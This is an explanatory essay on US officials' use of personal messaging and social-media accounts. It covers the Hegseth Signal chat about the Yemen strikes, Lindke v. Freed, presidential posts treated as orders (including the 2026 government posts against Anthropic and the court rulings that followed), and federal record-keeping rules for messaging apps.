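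Signal was not a reliable way to reach everyone. Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East and Ukraine, was in Russia for part of the period before the strikes. According to CBS News, he said he had no access to his personal devices until he got back, and the White House press secretary said the government had given him a classified server to use there. In Axios' *How Trump's team could've planned the Houthi strikes without Signal* (2025), six current and former senior officials who had worked on similar operations described the secure channels meant for these conversations, though they could see why Signal might have seemed quicker.

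### What Hegseth could decide and what he could not

The public argument in March was mostly about whether Hegseth had leaked classified information. As an original classification authority, the defense secretary can decide whether any information in his department needs protection as a national secret, and only the president can overrule him. Central Command had good grounds for classifying the email as SECRET, since its own guide required this for aircraft movements. But Kurilla answered to Hegseth, and the inspector general concluded that Hegseth had the authority to decide that the details he sent needed no classification.

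It is less clear that he had used this authority by 11:44 that morning. The executive order on classification sets out four processes for declassifying information, including review on request and automatic release after 25 years. None of them closely resembles an official deciding to declassify information while typing a message. Officials are also supposed to mark material as declassified before anyone handles it as unclassified. In mid-April, a Central Command official said that the information was still secret and that, to the command's knowledge, nobody had asked to declassify it.

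In a written statement to the investigators on July 25, Hegseth said he had chosen details that "were either not classified, or that I could safely declassify". The statement does not make clear which details belonged to each group, or whether he had declassified anything. A critic could say that he found the justification afterward, and a defender could reply that the head of a department does not need to complete paperwork to use his own authority. The inspector general recorded Hegseth's explanation but did not rule on whether he had followed the declassification procedure.

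He did not have to, because he based his finding against Hegseth on a rule that also covers unclassified information. Defense Department Instruction 8170.01 prohibits staff from doing official business on personal devices and from sending nonpublic information through messaging services the department does not control, "regardless of the service's perceived appearance of security". The instruction and later guidance give Signal as an example. Information is nonpublic until the department clears it for public release. Even if Hegseth had properly declassified the launch times, they were still nonpublic, and by his own account he was summarizing them for senior officials, not releasing them to the public.

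Hegseth had actual authority over the operation and the secrecy of its details, but he broke the rules by using the wrong channel. Whether a rule about how officials communicate can limit the authority of the person at the top is a separate question.

The instruction does allow exceptions, but three conditions must all hold:

- There is an emergency or another critical mission need.
- Official means of communication are unavailable, impractical or unreliable.
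- Using the outside service is in the interest of the department's or the government's mission.

Personal convenience or preference is not enough. An imminent strike might count as a critical need, and keeping cabinet members informed is in the government's interest. But Hegseth had official communications available and a specialist there to run them. The best argument for him is that some recipients may have been away from secure equipment, as Vance perhaps was on Friday, when he was at an event in Michigan. Hegseth did not make this argument in his statement.

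The process for approving an exception was unclear. The instruction allowed the heads of the department's components, including the secretary's office, to approve official use of an outside app, but it did not explain how. In October 2023 the department's chief information officer had set up a procedure that gave the final decision to the chief information security officer. The department revised the instruction on March 12, 2025, three days before the strikes, and left this procedure out. A defense secretary who read only the instruction might have thought he could approve his own use of Signal. Hegseth has not said that he did so, and the conditions would have applied anyway.

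### The messages that disappeared

US law requires officials who create a record on a personal messaging account to copy it to their official account when they send it, or forward it there within 20 days. Messages in the Signal group initially disappeared after a week. Waltz extended the timer to four weeks, but only for new messages. The department dated this change to March 16, but Waltz probably made it early in the afternoon of March 15. The clock on Hegseth's screenshots was 12 hours ahead of Washington, and they show the change just before Waltz's first report of a collapsed building. Hegseth had sent the launch times before the change, so those messages kept the one-week timer.

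By the time staff took the screenshots on March 27, three days after The Atlantic's first article, the policy debate and the strike schedule had disappeared from the chat. The remaining messages mostly offered congratulations and thanked Central Command, with many emojis. The screenshots also show that Bessent's account had cut the disappearing-message timer to eight hours on March 26, when the chat was already a national scandal.

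The inspector general found that Hegseth and his office had broken the records law and the department's own version of it. The department, by then also calling itself the Department of War, disputed this in an unsigned statement on September 24. It pointed out that March 27 was within the 20 days, that someone else had set the timer, and that Hegseth had been busy with a trip to the Indo-Pacific and meetings with foreign leaders.

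The dates support his defense only for the messages that were still on his phone. Others had already disappeared, including the most important one he sent. He had about a week to save that message, and could have quickly forwarded it himself or asked an aide to do it. The inspector general left these excuses out of his findings because the department sent no documents to support them.

The department also questioned The Atlantic's transcript because it lacked at least one message that was on Hegseth's phone. Vance had written, "This chat's kind of dead. Anything going on?" He sent that message after Goldberg had left the group, so Goldberg could not have had a copy. Its absence is no reason to doubt the rest of the transcript, and Hegseth confirmed that he had sent the 11:44 message.

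Hegseth refused to be interviewed, and a senior official in his office told the investigators they could not have access to his phone. The department had a fuller version of the chat, which the White House Counsel's Office had compiled from participants' phones and public reports, and which came up in a lawsuit over the messages. The department refused to give this version to its own inspector general, saying it had not created the record. The inspector general therefore had to rely on The Atlantic for the text of the chat. Clinton had also refused to be interviewed by her department's inspector general, and in both cases the official's side decided what to hand over from a personal channel.

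The phone mattered because this was apparently not the only chat. Eight officials said Hegseth had used Signal on the phone for other department business, such as arranging meetings and answering the press. One described a group called "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the department and where Hegseth sometimes gave staff tasks. Another official said Hegseth had posted the same strike details there. Tara Copp of the Associated Press had already reported that a second chat, which included his wife and brother, contained strike details. Without the phone, the inspector general could not verify what was in any of these groups.

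Hegseth's staff had also made it easier for him to use his personal phone at work. Nobody may bring a phone into the secretary's suite at the Pentagon, so in February 2025, at his request, his communications team ran a cable from a screen, keyboard and mouse in his office to the phone outside. Hegseth said he wanted it for non-official messages and that the setup was secure. Staff removed it by late April, before the inspector general could check it. Government staff had accommodated a boss's personal system before, when State Department technicians adjusted their filters to let Clinton's private email through.

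### The risk to pilots and Hegseth's defense

The inspector general found that Hegseth's message had created a security risk, which could have made the mission fail and put US pilots in danger. Hegseth had shared the strike times of crewed aircraft before they reached hostile territory. If the Houthis had obtained that information, they might have moved their people and equipment or prepared to hit back.

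Nothing like this happened. The only outsider known to have seen the message was Goldberg, who published the schedule only after officials had said that none of the chat was classified. The public version of the report gives no estimate of how likely an interception was. But the phones in the group were potential targets for foreign spies, and a mistake with a contact list had already sent the plan to an outsider. Hegseth replied that the mission was "a complete success", but its success shows only that the risk did not materialize.

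His statement also contains better arguments. He said he had described only open movements of US forces, which would be "readily apparent to any observer in the area". That would fairly describe jets already in the air, but the first ones were not due to take off for another 31 minutes, and no observer could have seen that drones would reach their targets at 2:15 p.m. Hegseth also said the details would be useless without others he had held back, but a commander who learns that American bombs will start falling in two hours can leave his headquarters without knowing the target list.

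Hegseth wrote that the message identified no locations or targets. This is literally true, since it contained no name or place, but it did reveal that the first target was one man and that US forces knew where he was. If the man or his guards had read it, they would have had two hours to move him.

Hegseth's claim that he had sent nothing different in substance from what went through official channels does not help him, because Kurilla had sent that same information on a secret network. Hegseth also mentioned that Kurilla's email had no markings showing which paragraphs were secret. Central Command should have included them, but without them, everything in the document counts as classified under the rules at the level shown at the top.

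The statement is mostly about classification, on which the inspector general largely accepted Hegseth's position. It does not mention Instruction 8170.01 or explain why he used Signal and his own phone when official systems were available.

The inspector general found that Hegseth had broken the messaging rule and the records law, and that his message had put the mission and its pilots at risk. When the report came out, Hegseth's spokesman called it a "TOTAL exoneration", and Defense One (2025) responded by quoting the finding on the messaging rule. The spokesman was partly right, because the inspector general accepted that Hegseth could decide what was classified and did not accuse him of leaking secrets. However, the inspector general had not tried to determine whether anyone had committed a crime.

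The report makes no recommendation about Hegseth, which may have made it look milder than it is. The inspector general explained that the Signal chat was one instance of a department-wide problem, and his companion report, DoD OIG (2025), recommended better training for senior officials to address it. The main report's only recommendation was for Central Command, which had sent the plan over the right network but had not marked each paragraph with its classification.

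## When a post on a personal social-media account is an official act

A post on an official's personal Facebook or X account can be official in two ways. It may be government speech, in which case the official has to respect the free-speech rights of people who reply. It may also be an order that subordinates have to carry out. A city manager who posts about leaf collection may be speaking for the city without giving an order, so a court can rule that a post is government speech without deciding whether anyone must obey it.

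US courts have considered in some detail when an official's posts count as government speech, because people sue officials who block them. They have considered whether a post counts as an order less often, and usually in cases mainly about something else.

### A city manager's Facebook page

James Freed opened a Facebook account as a college student, sometime before 2008. When he came close to the site's limit of 5,000 friends, he turned his profile into a public page, which anyone could read and comment on. In 2014 he became city manager of Port Huron, Michigan. He added the title to his page, with a link to the city's website, and described himself as "Daddy to Lucy, Husband to Jessie and City Manager".

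Freed ran the page himself and posted mostly about his family, his dog and his home repairs. He also shared news about leaf pickup, a press release from the fire chief and a city survey on housing, and he answered questions from residents. (One asked whether people in the city could keep chickens. They can.)

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Facebook user named Kevin Lindke commented on Freed's page that the city's response was "abysmal". He also complained, under a photo of Freed and the mayor picking up takeout, that the city's leaders were eating at an expensive place while residents suffered. Freed deleted the comments and later blocked Lindke.

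Lindke sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their rights while using state or local power. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so the case depended on whether Freed had acted as an official or a private citizen. If he ran the page as a private citizen, he could remove any comment he liked as an exercise of his own free speech.

The federal appeals courts disagreed about how to tell whether a post is official. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, looked for a formal tie between the account and the state. It asked whether the law required the official to have the account, whether public money or staff were used to run it, and whether it belonged to the office. It found none of these ties and ruled for Freed. The Second and Ninth Circuits paid more attention to whether an account looked official.

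The best-known case of that kind concerned Donald Trump's Twitter account, @realDonaldTrump, which he opened years before he became president. In 2017 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, and seven people he had blocked sued him. Blocked users could not see or reply to his tweets. The government's lawyers argued that the account was personal. But Trump used it to announce decisions, a White House aide helped him run it, and his press secretary had called the tweets official statements. In 2019 the Second Circuit ruled that he was using the account officially and could not block people for their views.

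That ruling is no longer a precedent. Twitter suspended the account in January 2021, and Trump left office the same month. In April the Supreme Court set the ruling aside as moot because there was no longer a live dispute, and did not decide whether the Second Circuit had been right.

### Real authority, openly used

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the disagreement three years later in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a unanimous court that an official's social-media activity counts as government action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the state on the matter in question and purported to use that authority in the post. The look of the page can help show that an official was purporting to speak for the state, but it cannot make up for a lack of authority.

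Barrett gave the example of a city manager who posts a list of local restaurants with health-code violations and deletes snarky comments about it. If public health is not part of a city manager's job, neither the post nor the deletions are acts of the city, however official they look. An official who misuses a power he does have is still acting for the state, as when a police officer with the power to arrest people uses excessive force in an arrest. The authority to speak may come from written law, or from a custom so long settled that it has the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* points out that the test is broader than the Sixth Circuit's in this respect. Barrett also warned courts not to find authority in a vague job description, because making official announcements has to be part of the job that the state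 actually gave the official.

An official with the authority to speak for the government does not use it every time he mentions work. Barrett imagined a school-board president who announces at a board meeting that the board has lifted its pandemic rules, then tells friends the same thing at a barbecue the next evening. Only the announcement at the meeting is official. A label such as "this is the personal page of James R. Freed" would have created a strong presumption that Freed's posts were private. Passing an account from one city manager to the next would suggest that its posts are official.

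Freed's page had no such label and may have contained posts of both kinds, so a court would have to go through it post by post. In Barrett's view, a post is most clearly official when a mayor cites a city ordinance to suspend a parking rule and announces this only on his own Facebook page. If he merely links to an announcement on the city's website, he is probably speaking for himself, perhaps to inform people or to win votes. If he used public staff to write the post, he would find it hard to deny that it was government business.

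It also matters whether an official deletes a comment or blocks a user. When Freed deleted a comment, a court would have to consider only the post it was attached to. Blocking on Facebook applied to his whole page, so a court would have to consider every post on which Lindke might have wanted to comment. An official who mixes family photos and city business on one page therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who keeps them apart. An official also cannot escape scrutiny by moving government business to a page he calls personal. A mayor who streamed a council meeting only on his own Facebook page would still be acting for the city.

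The justices sent the case back to the Sixth Circuit without deciding whether Freed had violated Lindke's rights. On the same day, they told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider a similar case about two California school-board members. The digital-rights group EFF, which had asked for a test more favorable to internet users, was disappointed. A commentary from the conservative Federalist Society, *Supreme Court Unanimously Establishes Restrictive Test for Public Officials' Social Media Posts*, also described the ruling as narrow.

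The Knight case would probably have come out the same way under this test, though for different reasons. A president has authority to speak for the government on almost anything, Trump plainly used that authority in some of his tweets, and blocking someone on Twitter affected all his tweets, including those. But *Lindke* would only have been a guide, because Section 1983 does not cover federal officials.

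The test's main weakness is that people reading a post cannot apply it. A restaurant owner who found her business on Freed's hypothetical list would naturally think the list was official, and she is unlikely to know what the city charter assigns to the manager. The Supreme Court accepted this weakness because a city should not be liable when an official claims powers it never gave him, and because officials have a right to talk about public affairs. The test is reasonable for a lawsuit, where lawyers have months to look up ordinances, but it is much less useful to a city employee who sees the mayor's post and has to decide that afternoon whether to stop writing parking tickets.

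The parking example assumes that the ordinance lets the mayor suspend the rule by announcing it. If the ordinance required a signed notice, the mayor would still be speaking officially in the post, but the old rule might remain in force.

### Transgender military service, 2017

On July 26, 2017, Trump announced in a series of tweets that the government would not "accept or allow" transgender people to serve in the military "in any capacity". He wrote that he had consulted his generals. The military had allowed transgender troops to serve openly since the previous year, and Trump did not explain in the tweets what would happen to them or when the ban would start.

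The next day, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the heads of the armed services that there would be "no modifications to the current policy" until the defense secretary had received the president's direction and issued guidance on how to carry it out. Dunford treated the tweets as notice of an order still to come, and did not question whether Trump had written them or whether a president could make such a decision.

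Trump issued the order in a memorandum on August 25. Unlike the tweets, it set dates, dealt separately with recruits and serving troops, and required the defense secretary to produce a plan. Transgender service members had already sued, and in October a federal judge in Washington blocked the main parts of the policy while the case continued. She reviewed the memorandum as the policy, but took the abrupt announcement on Twitter as a sign that the policy had received little deliberation. The administration later replaced the memorandum with a revised policy, which took effect in 2019 after the Supreme Court allowed it.

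Dunford's reply was defensible because the tweets left out most of what a personnel office would need. An officer who obeyed them that morning would have had to invent a rule for a sergeant halfway through an overseas tour, or for a recruit due to report on Monday. One could object that a general should not keep the commander in chief waiting when his wishes are plain, but the president could have called the defense secretary if the matter had been urgent.

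### Declassification by tweet

Two days before the tweets on transgender troops, Trump had accused The Washington Post on Twitter of inventing facts about his decision to end "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The New York Times then asked the CIA for records of such payments under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. The Times sued, arguing among other things that the president had in effect declassified the program by discussing it in public.

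In *New York Times v. CIA* (2020), the Second Circuit declined to infer from Trump's remarks that he had declassified anything. It held that declassification, "even by the President, must follow established procedures". But Trump had not claimed to be declassifying anything, and the government's lawyers denied that he had. The judges therefore did not have to decide what would happen if a president wrote that he was declassifying a particular document, and their statement about procedures may not settle that case. The ruling still weakens the argument that Hegseth could have declassified the Yemen launch times by typing them into Signal, though he did not have the president's powers and his supporters would dispute the comparison.

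Trump came much closer to an express order three months later. On October 6, 2020, he tweeted that he had "fully authorized the total Declassification" of all documents about the "Russia Hoax" and the Clinton email scandal, and added "No redactions!" Journalists who were already suing for records of the Russia investigation asked a federal judge, Reggie Walton, to hold the government to that statement. Walton wanted an explanation from Trump or from someone who had spoken to him.

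Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, said in a sworn statement that Trump had told him the tweets "were not self-executing declassification orders" and did not require the release of any particular document. When Trump did decide to declassify some papers on the Russia investigation, on his last full day in office, he signed a memorandum.

The October tweet was about as explicit as a post can be. The president, the one person with unquestioned power over the subject, wrote it in the past tense and ruled out exceptions. A records officer who believed it would have released secret files, with no way to recall them, on an order that the president had never given, according to his chief of staff.

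### The posts about Anthropic, 2026

Federal agencies acted on two posts in February 2026, and some agencies did so within hours. The posts were about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

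The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24 and gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic publicly refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The same post allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" to phase it out. A Treasury official reading the post could not tell whether the six months applied to the Treasury or whether it had to stop immediately.

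A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and ended the post with "This decision is final."

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, announced that same Friday that it was suspending Anthropic's models on a shared government platform. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. On Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's message and announced that his department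 was ending all use of the company's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access only "until further guidance is received".

These officials behaved very differently from Dunford, perhaps partly because their task was easier. Blocking software takes little planning, an agency can reverse it the following week, and agencies normally choose their own software. The government made much the same point in court, describing the removals as "internal IT housekeeping".

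The paperwork for Hegseth's designation came after his post. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, Anthropic received its notice on March 4, and the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of its products on March 5. These documents were narrower than the post. They excluded Anthropic from certain military systems but did not forbid a defense contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. The court papers treat the president's Truth Social post itself as the directive to the civilian agencies.

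### "Absolutely no legal effect at all"

Anthropic sued on March 9. At a hearing on March 24, Lin asked the government what law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors to deal with the company. The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, knew of none. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he agreed that this part of the post had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the department did not intend to end contracts over it. When Lin asked why Hegseth had written it, Hamilton answered, "I don't know". She found that "pretty surprising", Law & Crime reported.

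Hamilton still would not agree to a court order blocking the ban, because the department was assessing the situation and "will take action as needed". Contractors therefore faced a ban that the government had not withdrawn, even though it said the ban had no legal effect. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and law firms were advising clients to prepare alternatives to Claude. Two days after the hearing, Lin temporarily blocked the government from enforcing either post.

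In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin rejected the government's argument that the ban had no legal effect. The government had asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. Lin held that the ban was a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences that a court may review. The head of the department had issued it in unqualified terms, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving no more work to companies that disobeyed. She reasoned that if an order escaped review whenever its author lacked the power to give it, courts could never strike down an order for exceeding the author's power. She also cited a 2003 case in which an appeals court treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule.

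After finding that the ban was an order, the judge ruled it unlawful, since the government had conceded that no statute supported it. She thought it was a "close call" whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was also final when he posted it or became final only with the paperwork. She didn't decide that question because she considered the designation unlawful either way.

Her reasoning depended on who had issued the instruction, how definite it was, and what could happen to people who ignored it, not on whether the accounts were personal or official. This approach suits a contractor, who has to decide what to do before any court has ruled. Evidently, a post can be enough of an order for its targets to challenge it in court without giving anyone lawful power to enforce it.

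The government had somewhat more success defending Trump's post. Anthropic argued that he had no constitutional or statutory authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that the company had not proved this. She ruled against the agencies on other grounds, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. Anthropic also claimed that agencies had issued orders without legal authority. On that claim, Lin ruled against agencies that had made final decisions, including the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration. She ruled for Veterans Affairs because it had taken only interim steps, suspending access while it waited for guidance.

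By posting so quickly, Hegseth also undermined the formal designation that followed. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, which Lin took as a sign that officials had written the justification to fit a decision already made. She read the insults in both posts as evidence of the motive.

Another court took a different view of Hegseth's notices. He had signed two, under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge one of them separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the exclusion on September 25, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to the blog Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges found that the law involved was broader than the one Lin had considered and that the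 department had "ample support" for its decision. They also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the department later sent its evidence and considered the company's reply. They concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

The appeals court was reviewing a signed determination supported by a file, and the department had fixed some of the determination's faults through a later exchange of documents. Hegseth's broader ban existed only as a post and had no such file. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to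 agree.

### The case for taking posts at their word

Public posts have advantages over most other informal instructions from officials. Subordinates, journalists, judges and the people affected can all read the same words. During the Yemen debate on Signal, cabinet members relied on Stephen Miller's recollection of what the president had approved. The agencies that dropped Claude could read the president's own words and see when he posted them. Lin could reconstruct that Friday afternoon almost to the minute, whereas the Pentagon's inspector general had to use a magazine's transcript to find out what the defense secretary had written.

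Publicity also makes a forgery harder to sustain. If an intruder posts a false order to a minister's millions of followers, someone in the minister's office will probably see it within minutes and disown it, whereas the minister may not find out for weeks about one sent from their private email. The quick correction is little help to anyone who has already acted on the order. In July 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden and Barack Obama, among others, to advertise a cryptocurrency scam, and some people sent money before Twitter removed the posts.

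Another argument for treating a president's posts as official is democratic. Voters elect a president partly to direct the agencies, and much of what presidents tell their staff is never written on official paper. If a spoken instruction in the Oval Office can bind a cabinet secretary, it seems odd for a written, published one to count for less. Civil servants who insist on a signed memorandum could also use the delay to obstruct a policy they dislike.

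These are good reasons to believe that the official wrote the words and wanted people to read them, but they do not show that the official meant them as an order. Officials post for several audiences at once, and they may be announcing a decision, threatening an opponent or trying to improve a bargaining position. Hegseth called his decision final on February 27. On March 4 Michael, his own negotiator, emailed Anthropic about the disputed contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A defense contractor who had believed Hegseth and dropped Claude over the weekend would have acted on a decision that Hegseth's own department had not treated as final.

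The government has told courts that two emphatic posts, Trump's declassification tweet and Hegseth's ban on contractors, were not the orders they appeared to be. Strong wording is therefore poor evidence that an instruction is meant to take effect. A subordinate learns more by asking the official's office for the order itself, and can meanwhile take steps that are easy to undo, as Veterans Affairs did. The wait can be short. Trump took 30 days to sign his memorandum on transgender troops, but Hegseth signed his determination on Anthropic four days after his post. An office that wants something done the same afternoon can confirm the instruction by phone.

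## Why officials use personal accounts, and how records law responds

Clinton and Hegseth were unusual mainly because of their rank. When the State Department's inspector general reviewed the mailboxes of senior staff who had worked for Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, he found more than 90 department employees who had periodically done official business on personal email. He could not tell how often.

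A 2010 count found that in a single week, servers used by the secretary's office and its support staff sent more than 9,200 emails to 16 web-based services, such as Gmail and Hotmail. The count included emails to anyone who used those services, such as journalists, professors and spouses, so it doesn't show how many went to staff members' own accounts. By the time the inspector general asked about the count, the technicians no longer had the tool that had produced it.

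Newer figures have a similar weakness. In 2025 the Associated Press checked the phone numbers of government workers and elected officials in all 50 states and found more than 1,100 with accounts on encrypted apps, but some of them may use the apps only for personal conversations.

The Pentagon does not know how common the practice is among its staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion to its report on Hegseth released the same day, reviews seven earlier reports on the misuse of outside messaging services. The inspector general asked the department to measure the problem, but its intelligence and security office answered that it could not, partly for reasons of privacy and legal authority. The office instead offered a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a survey tentatively planned for 2027. The questions would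 ask supervisors whether they knew of staff using such services for work and whether they had done anything about it, so a supervisor who ran the office Signal group would be reporting on his own conduct. The inspector general did not accept the offer.

### Bad equipment and distant allies

Poor official technology is the motive with the best evidence, because investigators could examine the equipment as well as ask people for their reasons. In June 2011 Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had recently left as the State Department's director of policy planning, wrote to Clinton that "NO ONE uses a State-issued laptop" and that even high officials routinely used home email accounts to get their work done quickly. Slaughter was arguing for better technology and may have exaggerated.

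Staff in the Pentagon cases had stronger reasons for working outside approved systems. US Air Force staff in Romania, who were helping to move weapons to Ukraine, sent official information from personal devices over outside messaging services. Their command had not given them the equipment to work on approved systems, or proper guidance on what was classified. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, some Pentagon staff working from home used their own laptops and unauthorized video apps because parts of the department had not prepared for so many people to work remotely.

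Officials also need to reach people outside government, who may be unable to use its systems. During the pandemic, US regional military commands had trouble communicating with foreign partners, some of whom lacked the technology or the computer skills to use Pentagon tools. In 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer acknowledged that the department still could not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners.

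The evidence on speed comes mostly from officials' own explanations, such as Clinton's statement that her arrangement was convenient. Typing into a phone is probably faster than walking to a secure terminal, but it is hard to tell whether officials need the speed or just prefer their own phones.

The inspector general found that some Pentagon staff chose outside apps because they thought the apps were secure. Government advice gave this belief some support. After Chinese hackers broke into US phone companies, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials in December 2024 to use end-to-end encrypted messaging and named Signal as an example. This advice did not exempt anyone from the rules on nonpublic information or records, but an official who had not read it closely might have thought it did.

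White House aides under George W. Bush had a more unusual reason for using outside accounts. In 2007, a congressional inquiry into the firing of federal prosecutors drew attention to email accounts the Republican National Committee had given them. The White House said the accounts kept party work off government systems, as required by the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. That was a sensible reason to have a second account, but Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee found that the party had kept no email for 51 of the at least 88 officials who had one. It had kept about 140,000 emails for Karl Rove, Bush's chief political adviser, and more than half of these had gone to or come from government addresses.

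### Officials who wrote the motive down

It is hard to prove that officials use personal accounts to avoid disclosure, because those who want to leave no record have good reason not to say so, though a few have. David Morens, a senior adviser at the US National Institutes of Health, wrote to outside scientists in 2021 that he tried to use Gmail because his government email was "FOIA'd constantly", meaning people kept requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act. In another email he said he had learned how to make messages disappear after a request arrived but before the search began. Morens told a House subcommittee in 2024 that he had been joking in some of these emails, but the reason he gave for using Gmail was quite specific.

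Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic obtained similar messages from Scotland. In a WhatsApp group of officials, the senior civil servant Ken Thomson warned that the chat was "discoverable under FOI" and told colleagues to know where the "clear chat" button was. Jason Leitch, the Scottish government's national clinical director, called deleting his WhatsApp messages a "pre-bed ritual", a remark he told the inquiry was flippant. Scottish policy at the time let staff delete messages after saving the important points to the official record, so the deletions alone are weak evidence of motive. Thomson's warning is stronger evidence because he linked the button to information requests.

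More often, someone else infers the motive. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Brett Goldstein, who ran a technology unit called the Defense Digital Service, had regularly used an unauthorized app for official business. Four of his 11 subordinates described a perception that people used it to avoid information requests and record-keeping rules. That perception may have been correct, but the inspector general's summary does not include a finding that Goldstein had that purpose.

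A disappearing-message timer is also weak evidence of motive. An official may set one to hide a decision from an auditor, to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone, or to keep old chats from piling up. The record disappears in each case, so US law does not rely only on proof of why someone used the app.

### The 20-day rule

Congress passed the current rule, section 2911 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, in November 2014, about three months before the public learned of Clinton's server. Officers and employees of executive agencies who send an official message from a personal account have 20 days to get a complete copy into an official account. The rule's definition of a messaging account includes Signal as well as email. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had broken this rule.

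Suppose that on June 1 a senior official at a federal highway agency uses Signal on her own phone to send two messages to an engineer. In one, she asks to move their meeting from three o'clock to four. In the other, she writes, "Inspection looks fine. Tell the contractor to reopen the east lane Thursday." The chat deletes every message after a week.

She first has to work out what each message is. According to the National Archives' guidance on AI, information that an agency makes or receives is a federal record only if it is also worth preserving for what it documents or contains. The National Archives' May 2025 memo to agencies, *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications*, gives scheduling messages as an example of "transitory" records, which an agency may delete once it no longer needs them. The agency can therefore delete the message about the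 meeting after the meeting. It has to keep the message about the lane, because that message documents a decision and could matter in a dispute with the contractor.

The easiest way to comply is to copy an official account when sending. In email, she would add her work address. Signal can't copy an email address, but if her agency allows the app on her government phone, she could include that phone's account in the chat.

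Otherwise she has 20 days, until June 21, to forward a complete copy, but the timer will delete the message after seven, on June 8. A screenshot sent to her work email that evening would probably be enough if it showed the whole message, the date and the people in the chat. A memo about reopening the lane, written the next morning, would be a useful record and would be enough in Britain, but it would not be a complete copy of the message.

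The engineer should not assume that she has preserved the record. The 20-day rule applies to whoever creates or sends a record, but messages that staff receive in the course of agency business are federal records too. His copy is on the same one-week timer.

Once the lane message reaches her official account, her rank largely determines how long the agency keeps it. Under the National Archives' standard schedule for electronic messages, agencies keep designated senior officials' messages permanently and other staff members' messages for three to seven years. If nobody saves the message before June 8, the agency must report the unauthorized loss to the National Archives when it finds out.

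Few officials are likely to go through these steps for every text. The National Archives concedes in the same memo that judging messages one by one "can be time-consuming and unfeasible", and recommends software that copies them automatically. It warns elsewhere that without such software, agencies have to rely on employees to save their messages.

Automatic copying has its own risks. Mike Waltz, who had set up the Yemen chat, was using a modified version of Signal from TeleMessage, a company that archived messages for its customers. Two days after the date on the National Archives memo, the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen data from TeleMessage, including some archived messages. The company suspended the service. A second copy of an encrypted message gives spies another place to find it, so an archive needs to be as well protected as the original chat.

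### A file at his daughter's house

To decide whether a message is a public record, courts have generally looked at what it is about rather than who controls the account. In the United States, the leading federal case concerned John Holdren, Barack Obama's science adviser. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the White House science office for work emails in Holdren's account at a private research center. The office refused to search the account, arguing that the account was not under its control.

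The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument on July 5, 2016, the same day that Comey announced his findings on Clinton. Judge David Sentelle wrote that a department head likewise could not put paper documents out of the public's reach by "leaving them in a file at his daughter's house." Under the ruling, the agency could not refuse to search for emails just because its head had kept them on a personal account, but it did not have to release any particular email.

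California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2017, in a case about San Jose officials' messages on a downtown redevelopment. The city argued that it could not search its employees' private phones. The court suggested that employees could search their own accounts and describe the search in a sworn statement. This keeps the city's lawyers from reading employees' family messages, but it relies on the honesty of employees who may have something to hide.

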